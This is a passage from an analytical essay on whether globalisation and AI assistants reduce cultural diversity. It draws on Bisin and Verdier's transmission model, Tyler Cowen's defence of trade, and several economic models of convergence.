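If the parents who follow i are always more successful at passing on their custom, everyone ends up with custom i. But parents in a minority may try harder than those in a majority, who can leave the job to society because most of the adults a child might copy share their custom. If d rises enough as a custom becomes rarer, both customs survive. But if children need to meet several people who follow a custom before they adopt it, a rare custom is hard to pass on however much parents care.

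An assistant could weaken the protection that comes from parents' efforts. Suppose 30% of people follow a minority custom, and all parents succeed 60% of the time. The share stays at 30%. Now suppose that half of the children who would have copied a random adult ask an assistant instead, and that it always describes the majority's custom. The minority's share falls to 24% in the next generation and to about 19% in the one after. To keep it at 30%, minority parents would have to succeed about 84% of the time. (The assistant is an addition to Bisin and Verdier's model, and the numbers are only an illustration.)

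The parents might manage this if they noticed the problem. They can see their children watching foreign films, and many have objected. They are less likely to know what an assistant said about how to behave at a funeral. An assistant that described both customs, or asked which community the family belonged to, would remove much of the effect.

### Cowen's defence of trade

Tyler Cowen describes trade as widening choice within societies while making societies more alike, and thinks critics attach too much importance to the second effect. In *Globalization and Cultural Diversity*, Cowen (2003) observes that shops in both Germany and France now sell sushi and reggae. Cowen calls the critics' view a "collectivist concept of diversity" because it values people on one side of a border having things that people on the other side lack. Cowen instead values the range of lives and works an individual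 can choose from.

Cowen (2002), in *Creative Destruction*, distinguishes the diversity that exists in the world from the diversity people can enjoy. The world of 1450 was very diverse, but most people spent their lives in one small part of it. Larger markets also support unusual work. Reggae has sold mostly to foreigners since around 1970, and Canada's Inuit took up large-scale sculpture only after an outsider introduced soapstone carving in 1948. Sales of the sculptures have helped them keep many of their traditional ways of life.

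*Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* describes this as attractive but only partly convincing, in part because diversity across cultures may not be comparable to diversity within one. If so, more choice in Germany can't simply make up for a smaller difference between Germany and France. Effective numbers put both kinds of diversity on one scale, but they don't show whether the two should be valued equally.

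Rauch and Trindade's model suggests that the variety of cultural goods available in each country depends on other countries continuing to produce different things. If their industries shrink, that variety shrinks too, and the gain Cowen describes is temporary. Trade can also change what people want. In a model by Bala and Van Long, a taste that is common in a small country can die out after the country opens to trade, so people's satisfaction afterwards doesn't show that nothing was lost.

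Cowen's argument could support assistants or count against them. Someone in a remote village can ask about Persian poetry, Norwegian funerals or Jamaican music and get an answer in their own language, which gives individuals access to far more of the world's diversity. But Cowen's defence assumes that people have more options to choose from, and an assistant that gives everyone the same default answer offers very few. Restaurants went on serving local food when trade brought sushi, but when an assistant's default answer replaces a range of local ones, diversity falls within societies as well as between them.

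### When people converge by choice

Cowen thinks outsiders have little right to object if people know what they are giving up and decide it is worth it. In the book, as quoted in a sympathetic Carolina Journal review, he writes that "poorer societies should not be required to serve as diversity slaves". It would be wrong to keep people isolated and poor so that visitors could admire their customs.

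A related charge is that people who defend cultures treat them as fixed. Cowen mocks the idea that Bali reached perfection in 1968 and should never change. Many traditions are also less local than they seem. The glass beads in Ndebele art in South Africa came from what is now the Czech Republic, and the totem poles of the Pacific Northwest owe much to imported metal knives. Cowen argues that someone who values diversity should also value change over time.

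The charge is fair against anyone who wants to stop change, but someone can accept that a community's songs will change and still want its members, rather than a foreign company's training data, to have most of the influence over how. Assistants may be open to the same charge, because they can present a culture as more fixed than most of its members would, for example by putting a fjord in every Norwegian story. They learn from text that people have already written, and in the stories Rettberg and Wigers collected, they resolved nearly every conflict by reviving a tradition.

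Cowen also concedes that globalisation causes some losses. In Tahiti, people have neglected or abandoned traditional arts, such as making bark cloth, because the products were no longer profitable or had lost status to Western goods. Cowen expects globalisation to end some small, irreplaceable cultures, and hopes that places like Bhutan will keep theirs alive. The disagreement is therefore more about who should bear the cost of preventing such losses than about whether they occur.

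Individual choices also affect other people, so they may not add up to the result that people want. Economists disagree about whether this leads to too little convergence or too much. In a model by Lazear, a member of a minority who learns the majority's language makes trade easier for everyone but considers only the personal benefit, so people converge less than would be best for society. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing, a person who adopts the standard style ignores the value that a distinctive style has for others, so people may converge too much. Both effects are plausible when someone uses an assistant to write in English, since colleagues understand the message more easily but also lose a distinctive voice.

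In Maystre and colleagues' model, even a temporary opening to trade can change a country's culture permanently. While the market is open, companies make more products for the culture that the two countries share, and more parents raise their children in it. When the trade barriers return, too few people may still have the old tastes for companies to make products for them.

Someone who raises a child in English instead of Hakka usually knows that this is a decision about language and has some idea what will be lost, whereas someone who accepts ten suggested words in an email has decided only that the words will do. The warning notice in Röttger and colleagues' second experiment made no clear difference to people's preference for the AI version, and this is reasonable evidence that they wanted the text. But the notice did not mention that using the AI version would make them sound more like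 everyone else who used it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen that too.
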